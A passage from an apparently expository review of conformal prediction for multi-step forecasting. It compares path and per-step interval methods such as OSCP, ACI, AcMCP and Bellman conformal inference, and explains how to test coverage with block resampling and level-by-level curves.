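The first step is to choose which series to leave out. Suppose three series have errors (1, 9), (2, 3) and (4, 2), and the region must contain two of them. Keeping the first two requires radii of 2 and 9, which sum to 11. Keeping the first and third requires 4 and 9, which sum to 13, and keeping the last two requires 4 and 3, which sum to 7. The program picks the smallest sum, so it leaves out the first series. With 250 series, the region must contain 226, and there are about 10³³ ways to choose them.

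Pang and Margellos write this as a mixed-integer linear program, with a variable for each series that is 1 if the region must contain it and 0 otherwise. They make the program smaller before solving it. They can include a series from the start, without enlarging the region, if its error at every step is no larger than the 226th smallest error at that step. They can drop a series if its error at every step is larger than the radius in a solution they already have. The reduced program took a fraction of a second to solve in their tests. They couldn't solve the program of Cleaveland and colleagues with 250 fitting series, so they used 50 for it.

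The radii depend only on the series in the first half. Once they are fixed, each second-half series and the new series are scored by the same rule, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Pang and Margellos state that the regions from the first half alone are not valid.

If the first half has nine series and α is 0.1, the program must keep all nine, and the radii are the largest errors at each step. This is the same box that CopulaCPTS produced, with the same 81% coverage for two independent steps. OSCP then scores nine more series against the box and expands or shrinks it until it just contains all of them. This raises coverage to 90% because the second nine series set only one number, R, while the first nine set two, one for each step. The region grows with R, so each series enters it at a definite value of R, and these values rank the series.

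Cleaveland and colleagues split their data for the same reason, and so their method is valid whatever the program minimizes.

Series used for fitting can't also be used to compute the final quantile that guarantees coverage. In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues split 1,000 calibration trajectories of a simulated fighter jet between these two steps. When they used 400 trajectories for fitting instead of 100, the regions became slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of the coverage across repeated trials rose from about 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points because fewer trajectories remained for the final quantile. Pang and Margellos use equal halves, although their proof allows any split.

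The form of the correction matters when the fitting set is unrepresentative. Suppose the fitting series in the perfectly correlated example were unusually easy to forecast, so that both radii came out 10% too small, at 1.48 and 4.44. OSCP has to add 0.49 to the second radius to restore coverage, and it adds the same amount to the first, which becomes 1.97 instead of 1.645. Multiplying both radii by the same factor, as the weighted maximum does, would give 1.645 and 4.93. Adding a constant enlarges the radii by the largest proportion where the errors are small, usually at the first few steps.

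With so many series that the correction vanishes, the half-widths at the two steps are as follows.

| Method | Perfectly correlated errors | Sum | Independent errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction (CF-RNN) | 1.96 and 5.88 | 7.8 | 1.96 and 5.88 | 7.8 |
| Largest error, unscaled | 4.93 and 4.93 | 9.9 | 4.93 and 4.93 | 9.9 |
| Largest error, scaled by standard deviation | 1.645 and 4.93 | 6.6 | 1.95 and 5.85 | 7.8 |
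| Weights fitted by Cleaveland and colleagues | 1.645 and 4.93 | 6.6 | 1.69 and 7.67 | 9.4 |
| CopulaCPTS | 1.645 and 4.93 | 6.6 | 1.95 and 5.85 | 7.8 |
| OSCP | 1.645 and 4.93 | 6.6 | 2.27 and 5.27 | 7.5 |

Every region in the table contains 90% of the paths except the Bonferroni region, which contains 95% when the errors are perfectly correlated and 90.25% when they are independent. OSCP has the smallest sum for independent errors because it minimizes that sum. It misses the second step 7.9% of the time and the first only 2.3%, because allowing an extra miss at the second step reduces the width more. A user who cares most about the second step might well prefer the wider region.

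### Ellipsoids

All of these regions are boxes, with an interval or a circle at each step. Even when a high Monday usually comes with a high Tuesday, a box still includes the corner where Monday is far above its forecast and Tuesday far below, even if that never happens. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) plots regions for two outcomes whose true distribution has circular contours, and the rectangles from CopulaCPTS fit those contours poorly.

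Xu, Jiang and Xie (2024), in *Conformal prediction for multi-dimensional time series by ellipsoidal sets*, use an ellipsoid that tilts with the correlations. Their method, MultiDimSPCI, isn't for paths. It covers several quantities at one moment in one long series, such as the wind at several sites in the next hour. It takes the vector e of their errors, subtracts the average error vector ē, and computes the score

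(e − ē)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − ē),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of past errors, which records how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. The score is a squared distance that counts an error as small if it lies in a direction where errors are usually large. When Σ has no inverse, or nearly none, the method ignores the directions in which the errors hardly vary.

Because the scores in a single series depend on one another, Xu and colleagues train a model to predict the quantile of the next score from recent ones, rather than taking a plain quantile. They retrain the model as new observations arrive. They also let the region exclude an inner ellipsoid if that reduces its volume, so the region can be a shell that doesn't contain the forecast. Their guarantee is approximate. The gap between actual and stated coverage shrinks as the series gets longer and the forecaster gets better, under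 assumptions that include stable, well-behaved noise.

With many independent series, the same score gives an exact guarantee for a path. We treat the k errors of each series as one vector, estimate ē and Σ on the fitting series, score the certifying series, and take the conformal quantile of those scores. The rule about separate data still applies because Σ is fitted. For 25 steps, Σ has 325 distinct entries, so a few dozen fitting series would give a poor estimate. Xu and colleagues' algorithm computes Σ and the scores from the same errors, though they note that a separate set for Σ would give a simpler and tighter bound. Pang and Margellos warn that ellipsoids are more likely than balls to overfit when data are scarce.

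Suppose the two errors in the example, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, have a correlation of 0.8. The 90% ellipse then has an area of 26, which is 36% smaller than the scaled box's area of 41. But the box drawn around the ellipse is again wider than the scaled box, as in Wolf and Wunderli's calculation. Its half-widths are 2.15 and 6.44, about 16% larger than the scaled box's 1.85 and 5.54. A planner who checks whole scenarios against the region should use the ellipse, and one who reads off limits for each day should use the scaled box.

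He and Yang build an ellipsoid for a path from one long series. Their method, TRACK-J, divides the squared error at each step by the average of recent squared errors at that step and takes the mean over the steps:

score = (1/k) × (e₁²/s₁ + … + eₖ²/sₖ).

To find the threshold, the method gives more weight to past periods with conditions like the present ones, such as a similar temperature. As with MultiDimSPCI, the coverage is only approximate. The scales adjust the length of the ellipsoid along each step but don't tilt it, so the region doesn't use the correlation between steps. With perfectly correlated errors, the two terms of the score are equal, and the 90% region has half-widths of 2.33 and 6.98. It is wider than the scaled box and has a larger area, 51 compared with 32.

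An average also lets small errors on some days offset a large error on another. With seven independent errors of known scale, a 90% ellipsoid of this kind still contains a path that is 3.47 standard deviations off on one day, provided the other six days are perfect. The scaled box allows at most 2.43 on any day. Over 25 steps, the limits are 5.86 for the ellipsoid and 2.86 for the box. The ellipsoid may suit a baker who can make up for one bad day over the rest of the week, but it would be a poor guide for the dam manager.

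## Building intervals for each step from one long series

A bakery with one shop must set its intervals from the forecaster's past errors at that shop. The methods below do this for each day ahead, so they aim at per-step coverage.

### Errors that arrive late

Suppose the shop forecasts the next three days every evening. On Thursday evening it knows how some of its earlier forecasts turned out and is still waiting for others.

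| Forecast made on | One day ahead | Two days ahead | Three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday, known | Wednesday, known | Thursday, known |
| Tuesday | Wednesday, known | Thursday, known | Friday, unknown |
| Wednesday | Thursday, known | Friday, unknown | Saturday, unknown |
| Thursday | Friday, unknown | Saturday, unknown | Sunday, unknown |

An h-step error is known only h steps after the forecast. Once Thursday's sales are in, the newest one-day error comes from Wednesday's forecast, but the newest three-day error comes from Monday's. A back-test that files errors by forecast date can easily get this wrong and build Thursday's interval using the three-day errors of Tuesday's and Wednesday's forecasts, which depend on sales that haven't happened yet.

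Multi-step split conformal prediction is the simplest method that handles the delay correctly.

1. For each step h, keep the latest n errors whose outcomes are already known.
2. Apply split conformal prediction to these errors to get the interval at step h.
3. The next evening, add the newest error at each step and drop the oldest.

Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, set the upper and lower limits separately. They rank all the signed errors (outcome minus forecast) for the upper limit, and the same errors with their signs reversed for the lower limit. This suits sales that jump up more often than they drop, but each side of a 90% interval may then miss only 5% of the time, so a finite interval needs 19 errors per step instead of 9. They also test a version that gives recent errors more weight, with each error counting 1% less than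 the one a day newer. However long the record, these weights add up to less than 99, and the unknown new error has a weight of 1, which is more than 1% of the total. A 99% interval with equal tails allows only 0.5% on each side, so with these weights it is always infinite.

Wang and Hyndman do not prove a coverage guarantee for either version. At best, a user can hope for approximate coverage on a stationary series, as described earlier for split conformal prediction.

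### Using the correlation between errors

Errors at neighbouring dates are alike because they share causes. Suppose each day brings an unforeseeable surprise, and part of its effect carries over to later days. The error in Monday's three-day forecast comes from the surprises on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and the error in Tuesday's comes from those on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so they share two surprises. Wednesday's forecast shares one surprise with Monday's, and Thursday's shares none. So if the forecaster makes full use of the past, its h-step errors are correlated when the forecasts are up to h − 1 days apart, and uncorrelated beyond that.

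In one of Wang and Hyndman's simulations, each value is 0.8 times the previous value, minus 0.5 times the one before that, plus a random shock. The three-step forecast error is the newest shock plus 0.8 times the middle one plus 0.14 times the oldest. This gives a correlation of 0.55 between errors one day apart, 0.08 between errors two days apart, and zero beyond that.

Their method, AcMCP (autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction), is meant to exploit this correlation. It extends conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani published in 2023 for forecasts one step ahead. For each step and each side of the interval, the distance from the forecast to the limit is the sum of three parts:

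- a tracker, which rises by η(1 − α) after a miss and falls by ηα after a hit, where α is the miss rate allowed on that side and η is a tenth of the largest recent error;
- a correction based on the running total of excess misses, which grows steeply and becomes infinite if the total gets too large;
- a prediction of the next error, which averages two small models.

One of the two models is a moving-average model fitted to the known h-step errors, with correlation up to lag h − 1. The other regresses the h-step error on the errors at shorter steps of the same forecast. Those errors are still unknown, so the regression uses predictions of them.

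The delay removes most of the benefit of using the correlation. On Thursday evening, the newest known three-day error is from Monday's forecast, which shares no surprises with the one the shop is making now. A moving-average model with correlation up to lag h − 1 can predict only its own average h steps past its last observation, and the regression's inputs come from predictions of the same kind. The predicted error should therefore be close to the average recent error at that step, which still helps if the forecaster is persistently too low or too high.

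The experiments are consistent with this. In the simulation, AcMCP's limits mostly overlap with its limits when the error prediction is left out. On real electricity demand, the error prediction narrowed the intervals, particularly for steps further ahead, as a correction for persistent error would.

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the prediction. Over n forecasts at step h, the share of outcomes inside their intervals is at least

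1 − α − 2(c·g(n) + h)/n.

The h comes from the delay, and c·g(n) is the number of excess misses on one side at which the correction takes full effect. With the correction Wang and Hyndman use in their experiments, g(n) grows like n/log n. The first part of the shortfall therefore shrinks only like 1/log n, and it halves as the number of forecasts rises from 100 to 10,000.

### Adaptive conformal inference

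Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miscoverage level and leave the errors unchanged. Their method, usually called ACI, keeps a working level αₜ that may differ from the target α.

1. Build the interval for time t as in split conformal prediction, but with αₜ in place of α.
2. Observe the outcome. Set missₜ to 1 if it fell outside the interval and to 0 if it fell inside.
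3. Update the level: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens later intervals. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

Adding up T updates gives αₜ at the end as α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses), and rearranging gives

(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − final level)/(γT).

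The gap is therefore small if the level can't drift far. Gibbs and Candès make the interval infinite when the level is below 0 and empty when it is above 1. An infinite interval can't miss, so a negative level always rises, and an empty one always misses, so a level above 1 always falls. The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and hence

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses to defeat the method. With γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points, after 1,000 steps and about 1.8 points after 10,000.

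The published bound for ACI covers both undercoverage and overcoverage, which makes its guarantee against undercoverage look much weaker than it is. Misses lower the level, which starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005. Each miss beyond the expected 10% lowers it by 0.005, so there can never be more than 0.105/0.005 = 21 excess misses. Coverage over 1,000 steps is therefore at least 87.9%. The bound's 18 points apply only to overcoverage, where they don't help because coverage can't exceed a 90% target by more than 10 points.

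For this protection, the method must sometimes return an infinite interval. In the artificial series whose errors grow every day, each new error is larger than all earlier ones, so every finite interval misses. After 23 misses in a row, the level is below zero and the interval is infinite. From then on, the method returns on average nine infinite intervals for each finite one that misses. Coverage tends to exactly 90%, but the baker learns as little as from the ten-sided die. A method that returned only finite intervals would be worse, because an opponent could always put the next outcome outside the interval. For this reason, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) require an interval that contains everything as a safeguard in *Bellman Conformal Inference*.

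Users who want to avoid infinite intervals may stop the level before it reaches zero, but the guarantee then no longer holds. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states the bound only for a level that can move freely, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* warns that a lower limit on the level may break the guarantee.

#### Several steps ahead

For a multi-step forecast, we run one copy of the method per step, and the copy for step h is updated h steps after each forecast. The level can fall further below zero than in the one-step case, because when it crosses zero, the outcomes of up to h − 1 forecasts with finite intervals are still unknown, and all of them may be misses. By the same argument as before, the number of excess misses at step h is at most α₁/γ + h. This bound is 21 for the first day ahead and 27 for the seventh, and 27 misses are 2.7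 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts. The multi-step paper omits the delay and uses the one-step bound for every step, which is a small error at short horizons.

The paper also suggests larger step sizes for forecasts further ahead. In its hourly electricity example, raising the step size γ from 0.005 to 0.013 at the fifth hour changed the miss rate from 29.5% to 29.8%, against a target of 30%. The average width rose only from 1.01 to 1.03, but the working level fluctuated widely.

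#### Choosing the step size

A larger γ makes the level react faster but also makes it less stable. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 because the level then moved smoothly in their experiments while still following visible shifts. In their theory, the best γ is proportional to the square root of how far the ideal level moves from one step to the next, which nobody can observe.

Suppose the shop has stored 1,000 errors and a new supermarket opens next door, after which every one-day error is larger than all 1,000. The 100th largest error sets the width of an ordinary 90% interval, so the shop would miss 100 days in a row before the width reached the size of the new errors. With γ = 0.005, the working level falls after each miss, so the method uses larger and larger stored errors and reaches that size after 19 misses.

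A very large γ causes infinite intervals even when the data distribution has not changed. With γ = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.09. Two misses in a row take it from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next eight intervals are infinite. On stock and search data, Yang and colleagues found a moderate share of infinite intervals with γ = 0.1 and none with γ = 0.008.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock price volatility, using the latest 1,250 trading days for both the forecaster and its errors. They plotted coverage over moving windows of 500 days. With a fixed level, coverage for Fannie Mae fell sharply in the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, it stayed within the range expected if each interval independently had a 10% chance of missing. They plotted four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that ACI did well on all 12.

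The long-run guarantee still allows a month of poor coverage. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès adjust the step size over time and bound the coverage error over short stretches, without knowing the size of the shift in advance.

### Intervals that are wider on difficult days

ACI changes the width in response to past misses, so it cannot account for Saturday being harder to forecast than Tuesday unless the score contains that information.

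A normalised score, like the one that Papadopoulos and colleagues used for bank queues, divides each error by its predicted size:

score = |y − ŷ| / σ̂(x),

where ŷ is the forecast and σ̂(x) is a second model's estimate of the typical error in conditions x, such as the day of the week. If q is the conformal quantile of these scores, the interval is ŷ ± q·σ̂(x), so a Saturday with twice the expected error gets an interval twice as wide.

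*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes two weaknesses of scaling intervals by σ̂, an estimate of the error size. When errors are equally large everywhere, estimating σ̂ only adds noise and widens the intervals. More seriously, the model for σ̂ has to learn from the forecaster's training errors to keep the calibration set untouched. If the forecaster is a neural network that fits its training data almost perfectly, those errors are near zero and give little information about which days are hard to forecast.

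Their alternative skips the single forecast and predicts the limits directly.

1. Train a model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcome. The training loss for the 95% quantile charges 19 times as much for a prediction that is a loaf too low as for one that is a loaf too high, so the model settles where about 95% of outcomes fall below it.
2. On the calibration set, compute the score max(low − y, y − high). It is positive if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and negative if it fell inside.
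3. Take the usual conformal quantile of the scores. Call it Q.
4. For a new case, the interval runs from low − Q to high + Q.

Suppose the model predicts 180 to 230 loaves for a Tuesday and 300 to 420 for a Saturday. Sales of 240 on that Tuesday would score 10, and sales of 200 would score −20. If Q is 12, the intervals become 168 to 242 for the Tuesday and 288 to 432 for the Saturday. If the model's ranges were too wide, Q is negative and the intervals shrink.

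Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets with 20 random splits each, for a target of 90%. They scaled the outcomes so that widths are comparable. These are the averages with neural networks:

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Normalised score | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| Quantile regression without calibration | 1.49 | 88.5% |

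The first three methods have nearly the same coverage, so the difference in interval width reflects a difference in efficiency. The uncalibrated network produces wider intervals and still falls short of its target coverage, even though it had more training data.

The guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage requires exchangeable cases, and these data sets were not time series. For a single series, we can compute the same scores at each step and use ACI to set the level. Gibbs and Candès mention this score as an option. The long-run guarantee applies because the update depends only on whether each interval contained the true value.

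### Predicting the size of the next error

*EnbPI*, which Xu and Xie introduced in 2021, needs no separate calibration set. It trains many copies of the forecaster, each on a random resample of the data. For each past day, it combines the forecasts of the copies that were not trained on that day and uses the result to compute an out-of-sample error. As new outcomes arrive, the newest errors replace the oldest in a fixed window. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) contrasts this window with ACI's update of the level. Without such an update, EnbPI's coverage is only approximate, and the proof assumes that the errors are stationary and that their dependence fades with time. A supermarket opening next door to a shop would violate the stationarity assumption for forecasts of the shop's sales.

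Sousa, Tomé and Moreira (2022), in *A general framework for multi-step ahead adaptive conformal heteroscedastic time series forecasting*, combine EnbPI's resampling with quantile regression and ACI. EnbPI forecasts recursively, using Monday's forecast in place of Monday's actual sales to forecast Tuesday's, so errors accumulate. Sousa and colleagues instead train the model to predict all steps at once. Their method is the most complete of this group, but its guarantee also applies only to long-run coverage.

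Xu and Xie's later method, *SPCI* (2023), predicts the quantiles of the next error from the most recent errors, as MultiDimSPCI does for several quantities at once. If a shop has sold more than forecast three days running, the interval for tomorrow can move up. Under suitable assumptions, its coverage approaches the target in each situation as the data grow, which is a stronger guarantee than reaching the target on average over time. To forecast several steps ahead, SPCI uses a separate forecaster and quantile model for each step. Wang and Hyndman point out that nobody has analysed this version separately.

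The delay also affects SPCI. For a forecast 12 months ahead, every known error comes from a forecast made at least 12 months ago. When Wang and Hyndman applied SPCI to monthly restaurant spending, using the latest ten errors, its intervals contained too few of the actual values at all 12 steps, and the shortfalls were largest at the longer horizons.

Huang and Qiu look for the size of the error inside the forecaster. They take neural networks that others have designed for forecasting, trained to predict 96 steps from the previous 96, and leave them unchanged. The last layer of such a network turns a set of internal features into forecasts. Huang and Qiu feed the same features to a small second network and train it on validation data to predict the 90% quantile of the absolute error at each step. The interval is

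forecast ± (predicted quantile + a),

where a is a separate adjustment for each step, which rises by γ(1 − α) after a miss and falls by γα after a hit.

This method doesn't retrain the large network, but it needs access to its internals, so it won't work on a vendor's product that returns only forecasts. Huang and Qiu bound long-run coverage and also the average gap between 90% and the chance of coverage at each moment. This second bound shrinks as the second network's predictions improve. It applies at the best value of γ, but the theorem doesn't show how to find that value.

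### Setting several widths together

The methods so far choose each width without regard to the others. Yang and colleagues look ahead. At each time, Bellman conformal inference takes the forecaster's own intervals for the next three steps, at every possible level, and solves

minimise (sum of the widths) + λ × (expected excess of the miss rate over α).

The weight λ rises after a miss and falls after a hit, the opposite of the working level in ACI. Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards from the third step. The method uses only the level planned for the first step, then plans again when the next outcome arrives. If λ exceeds a maximum, the interval contains every possible value.

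Over any K consecutive forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most (c + 1)/(cK), where c is the ratio of λ's step size to its maximum. With c = 0.1, the bound is 1.1 percentage points over 1,000 forecasts. The guarantee holds even if the forecaster's intervals are poor, but it applies only to the next step. A baker who runs the method on Sunday gets a calibrated interval for Monday, but the plans for Tuesday and Wednesday are only intermediate calculations.

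Yang and colleagues obtained shorter intervals than ACI did when the forecaster's own intervals were badly calibrated. On stock volatility, where the forecaster's intervals were already nearly calibrated, ACI produced the shortest intervals. Looking seven to nine steps ahead instead of three shortened the intervals only a little more, and it made up to 6% of them infinite on two data sets.

Minimising total width under an average miss rate can lower coverage on the most uncertain days. Suppose a bakery's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 loaves on six days of the week and 30 on Saturdays. The smallest total width that averages 90% coverage has 93% coverage on the other six days and 71% on Saturdays. This is about 5% narrower than giving every day 90% coverage, but the intervals miss most often on Saturdays, when errors tend to be largest. A long-run average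 over all days wouldn't reveal this.

Li and colleagues' method, O²CP, keeps a separate guarantee for each step. It runs ACI or a similar method at every step and treats the resulting level as the middle of an allowed range. If the level is 0.1 and the user allows a change of half that amount in either direction, the method may use anything from 0.05 to 0.15. It then chooses the levels for all steps jointly, using past forecasts that resemble the current one to estimate which steps tend to miss at the same time. The objective rewards levels that would have been right on those past occasions and penalises paths with too many misses. Because it doesn't include interval widths, there is less to gain from sacrificing coverage at the difficult steps.

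The guarantee still holds because the update depends on actual misses. If the optimisation always picked 0.15, the shop's intervals would miss too often, and the middle of the range would fall until the miss rate returned to 10%. When the level reaches zero, the range shrinks to a single point and the interval is infinite, as in ordinary ACI.

On vehicle paths, adding this step to ACI reduced the average area of the regions by 16%, from 3.56 to 2.98. On electricity demand, the average width didn't change. The vehicle result is hard to interpret because the actual coverage of both versions was off by about 8 percentage points on average over eleven target levels, and that average doesn't show whether coverage was too high or too low. Li and colleagues got similar results when they froze the levels so that misses no longer changed them, so on these data the feedback mainly added the coverage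 guarantee.

None of the methods in this section guarantees whole-path coverage.

| Method | Guarantee | Steps | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step split conformal | Approximate at best, if the series is stationary | Each | Number of stored errors |
| AcMCP | At least 1 − α in the long run, for any series with finite errors | Each | η, the correction function, the number of stored errors |
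| Multi-step ACI | 1 − α in the long run for any series, if infinite intervals are allowed | Each | γ, the starting level, the number of stored errors |
| Quantile regression or normalised score, without ACI | At least 1 − α, if the cases are exchangeable | The step it was calibrated for | Model for the quantiles or error sizes |
| EnbPI | Approximate, if the errors are stationary and their dependence fades | The next; further steps by recursion | Number of resamples, window length |
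| SPCI | Approaches 1 − α as the data grow, under assumptions | The next; no separate proof for later steps | Quantile model, how many recent errors it uses |
| Huang and Qiu's method | 1 − α in the long run, if the errors are bounded | Each | γ, the second network |
| Bellman conformal inference | 1 − α in the long run for any series | The next only | Steps to look ahead, maximum and step size of λ |
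| O²CP | 1 − α in the long run, under the conditions of the method it extends | Each | That method and its γ, width of the range, penalty |

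## Checking coverage at every level, over time and across cases

The guarantees in the last two sections either assume something about the data or hold only in the long run. So a baker who wants to know whether the 90% intervals work must count hits and misses on data that was not used to train the forecaster or calibrate the intervals.

### The coverage curve

1. Set aside test data. With many series, keep whole series out of training and calibration. With one series, take the latest stretch and go through it in time order, building each region only from errors known on that date.
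2. Choose several levels from 50% to 99%, for example 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.
3. At each level, build the region for every test case and record whether it contains the outcome. For whole-path coverage, a path counts once, as a hit or a miss.
4. Plot the share of hits against the stated level, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.

If a point falls below the diagonal by more than chance explains, the regions are invalid at that level. If it falls far above the diagonal, they are wider than necessary. For split conformal prediction with n calibration scores, average coverage that exceeds the nominal level by more than 1/(n+1) needs an explanation.

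The top of the curve can mislead when the calibration set is small. With 19 scores, every region above the 95% level is infinite and therefore has 100% coverage. It is best to count infinite regions separately. ACI also needs a separate run for each level, because its misses at one level determine its later intervals at that level.

Checking coverage only at 90% gives little information about coverage at other levels. Suppose a vendor's software models errors with a normal distribution that has the correct standard deviation, but the real errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large errors.

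| Stated level | Actual coverage | Width compared with the right width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 38% too wide |
| 80% | 84% | 13% too wide |
| 90% | 90% | 1% too wide |
| 95% | 94% | 7% too narrow |
| 99% | 97% | 21% too narrow |

Someone who tested only the 90% intervals would approve the software, but a baker who relied on its 99% intervals to avoid running out of flour would run out 2.6 times as often as promised.

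Conformal prediction sets the region for each level from its own quantile of the errors, so it avoids this mistake while the data are exchangeable. After a shift, coverage drops by different amounts at different levels. If errors are normally distributed and the forecasts suddenly become too low by one standard deviation, coverage falls from 50% to 33%, from 90% to 74%, and from 99% to 94%.

### How far chance moves the curve

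With m independent test cases and true coverage p, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/m). At the 90% level it is 3.4 percentage points with 80 test series and 1.3 points with 500. Measured coverage on 80 series therefore can't reliably distinguish a valid region from an invalid one whose true coverage is 87%.

The 99% level is harder to check because misses are rare. Among 80 series, a region with true coverage of 99% has no misses 45% of the time, and one with 97% has none 9% of the time. The 50% level gives more information about a wrongly shaped error distribution. In the Laplace example with 500 test cases, the coverage gap at 50% is about five standard errors, compared with less than four at 99%.

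The points on one curve are correlated because every level uses the same test cases. If the calibration set happens to contain easy cases, coverage drops along the whole curve, so five points slightly below the diagonal may reflect a single unlucky sample.

That calibration draw adds its own spread, which follows the Beta distribution described earlier. With n calibration cases and m test cases, the variance of the measured coverage is roughly

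α(1 − α) × (1/n + 1/m),

so a large test set can't make up for a small calibration set. These are the resulting standard deviations for a 90% region, in percentage points:

| Calibration cases | 80 test cases | 500 test cases | Unlimited test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 999 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The spread that matters depends on the purpose. A baker who has already calibrated wants to know the coverage of those particular intervals, so only the test cases add noise to the estimate. A researcher comparing two methods wants their coverage over many calibration sets, and one calibration set gives only one sample of that coverage.

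To get more draws, researchers often pool the calibration and test scores, shuffle them and split them again a hundred times. For split conformal prediction without ties, the average coverage over such splits approaches r/(n+1), where r is the rank that sets the width. This happens with any data, because shuffling makes the scores exchangeable. In the artificial series whose errors grow every day, reshuffled splits would give 90% coverage, although the intervals miss every day in time order. Reshuffling is therefore useful for testing the code, but it can't show whether the method suits a time series.

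### Test cases that overlap

The standard error formula needs independent test cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that full conformal prediction's misses at different times are independent if the data are exchangeable and each one-step prediction uses all the earlier data. Multi-step forecasts lose this independence even when the data are exchangeable, because neighbouring forecasts predict some of the same days.

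Suppose the baker with one shop forecasts the next seven days every evening for a year and measures whole-path coverage. That gives 365 paths, but each path shares six of its seven days with the one before, so one unusual day can cause seven misses in a row. If the correlation between the misses of two paths is proportional to the number of days they share, the variance is seven times what the formula gives. The standard error is then 4.2 points instead of 1.6, the same as for 52 separate weeks. More generally, a horizon of k steps reduces the effective number of test cases by a factor of about k.

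Readers can easily miss this in the real-data experiments of He and Yang, who tested 90% regions for ten-hour paths of wind power and bicycle rentals on the last 2,000 starting times of each series. By the same reasoning, those 2,000 starting times are worth about 200 separate paths, so the coverage estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. He and Yang report a standard deviation of 0.00 beside the overall coverage figures, but it comes from 100 runs on the same series that differ only in the random parts of the algorithms, so it doesn't measure how much coverage would vary on new data.

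Pooling steps causes the same problem. With 80 vehicles and 25 steps, there are 2,000 hits and misses, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points for per-step coverage. If misses at any two steps of a path have a correlation of 0.5, the actual standard error is 2.4 points. If they always occur together, it is 3.4 points, the same as for 80 independent observations.

Block resampling estimates the standard error without assuming independence.

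1. List the hits and misses in time order. Suppose there are T of them.
2. Form every block of ℓ consecutive entries.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them until there are T entries. Compute the coverage of this artificial record.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Each block keeps its dependent entries together, so the artificial records vary about as much as real ones would. When there are many independent series, each block is one whole series with all its steps.

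Choosing the block length ℓ is difficult. The review *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) notes that results can be sensitive to it, and that the best length for estimating a variance grows in proportion to the cube root of the record length. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) gives the same rate for one-sided confidence limits. The rate alone doesn't determine the length. The cube root of 365 is about 7, which is too short in the bakery example. Blocks of seven paths would on average give a standard error of about 3.4 points, because the joins between blocks break up the dependence. Blocks of 28 give about 4.0, closer to the correct 4.2, but a year holds only 13 separate blocks of that length, so the estimate is noisy. It's sensible to try several lengths, all longer than the horizon, and to distrust a conclusion that depends on the choice.

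### Perfect coverage from useless regions

Like the ten-sided die, a fixed schedule can give perfect coverage without any information. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that returns the largest possible region for the first 90% of time steps and a region of radius zero for the last 10%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes among its methods a "Trivial Predictor" that spreads infinite and empty regions evenly. At the 90% level, it returns nine infinite regions and one empty one in each cycle of ten steps, so the coverage error returns to zero at the end of every cycle.

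These rules pass the check in step 4 above, with coverage curves on the diagonal at every level. Coverage over a moving window would expose the rule that puts all its misses at the end, but not the one that spreads them evenly, which has exactly 90% coverage in any ten consecutive steps. That rule may also have about 90% coverage in village shops, in city shops and at every step of the horizon.

Grouping the test cases by the size of their regions does expose it, since the infinite regions have 100% coverage and the empty ones 0%. This check is useful for serious methods too. If intervals in the widest fifth cover 99% of outcomes and those in the narrowest fifth cover 75%, the widths vary more than the difficulty of the forecasts does. If a method gives every case the same width, we can't group by size and need to look at the cases themselves.

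### Why no method can guarantee coverage in every case

An overall average can hide the hard cases, so we would like coverage of at least 1 − α for each possible input x:

P(outcome in region | input = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x.

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage at each value of x only if its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this result, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates it.

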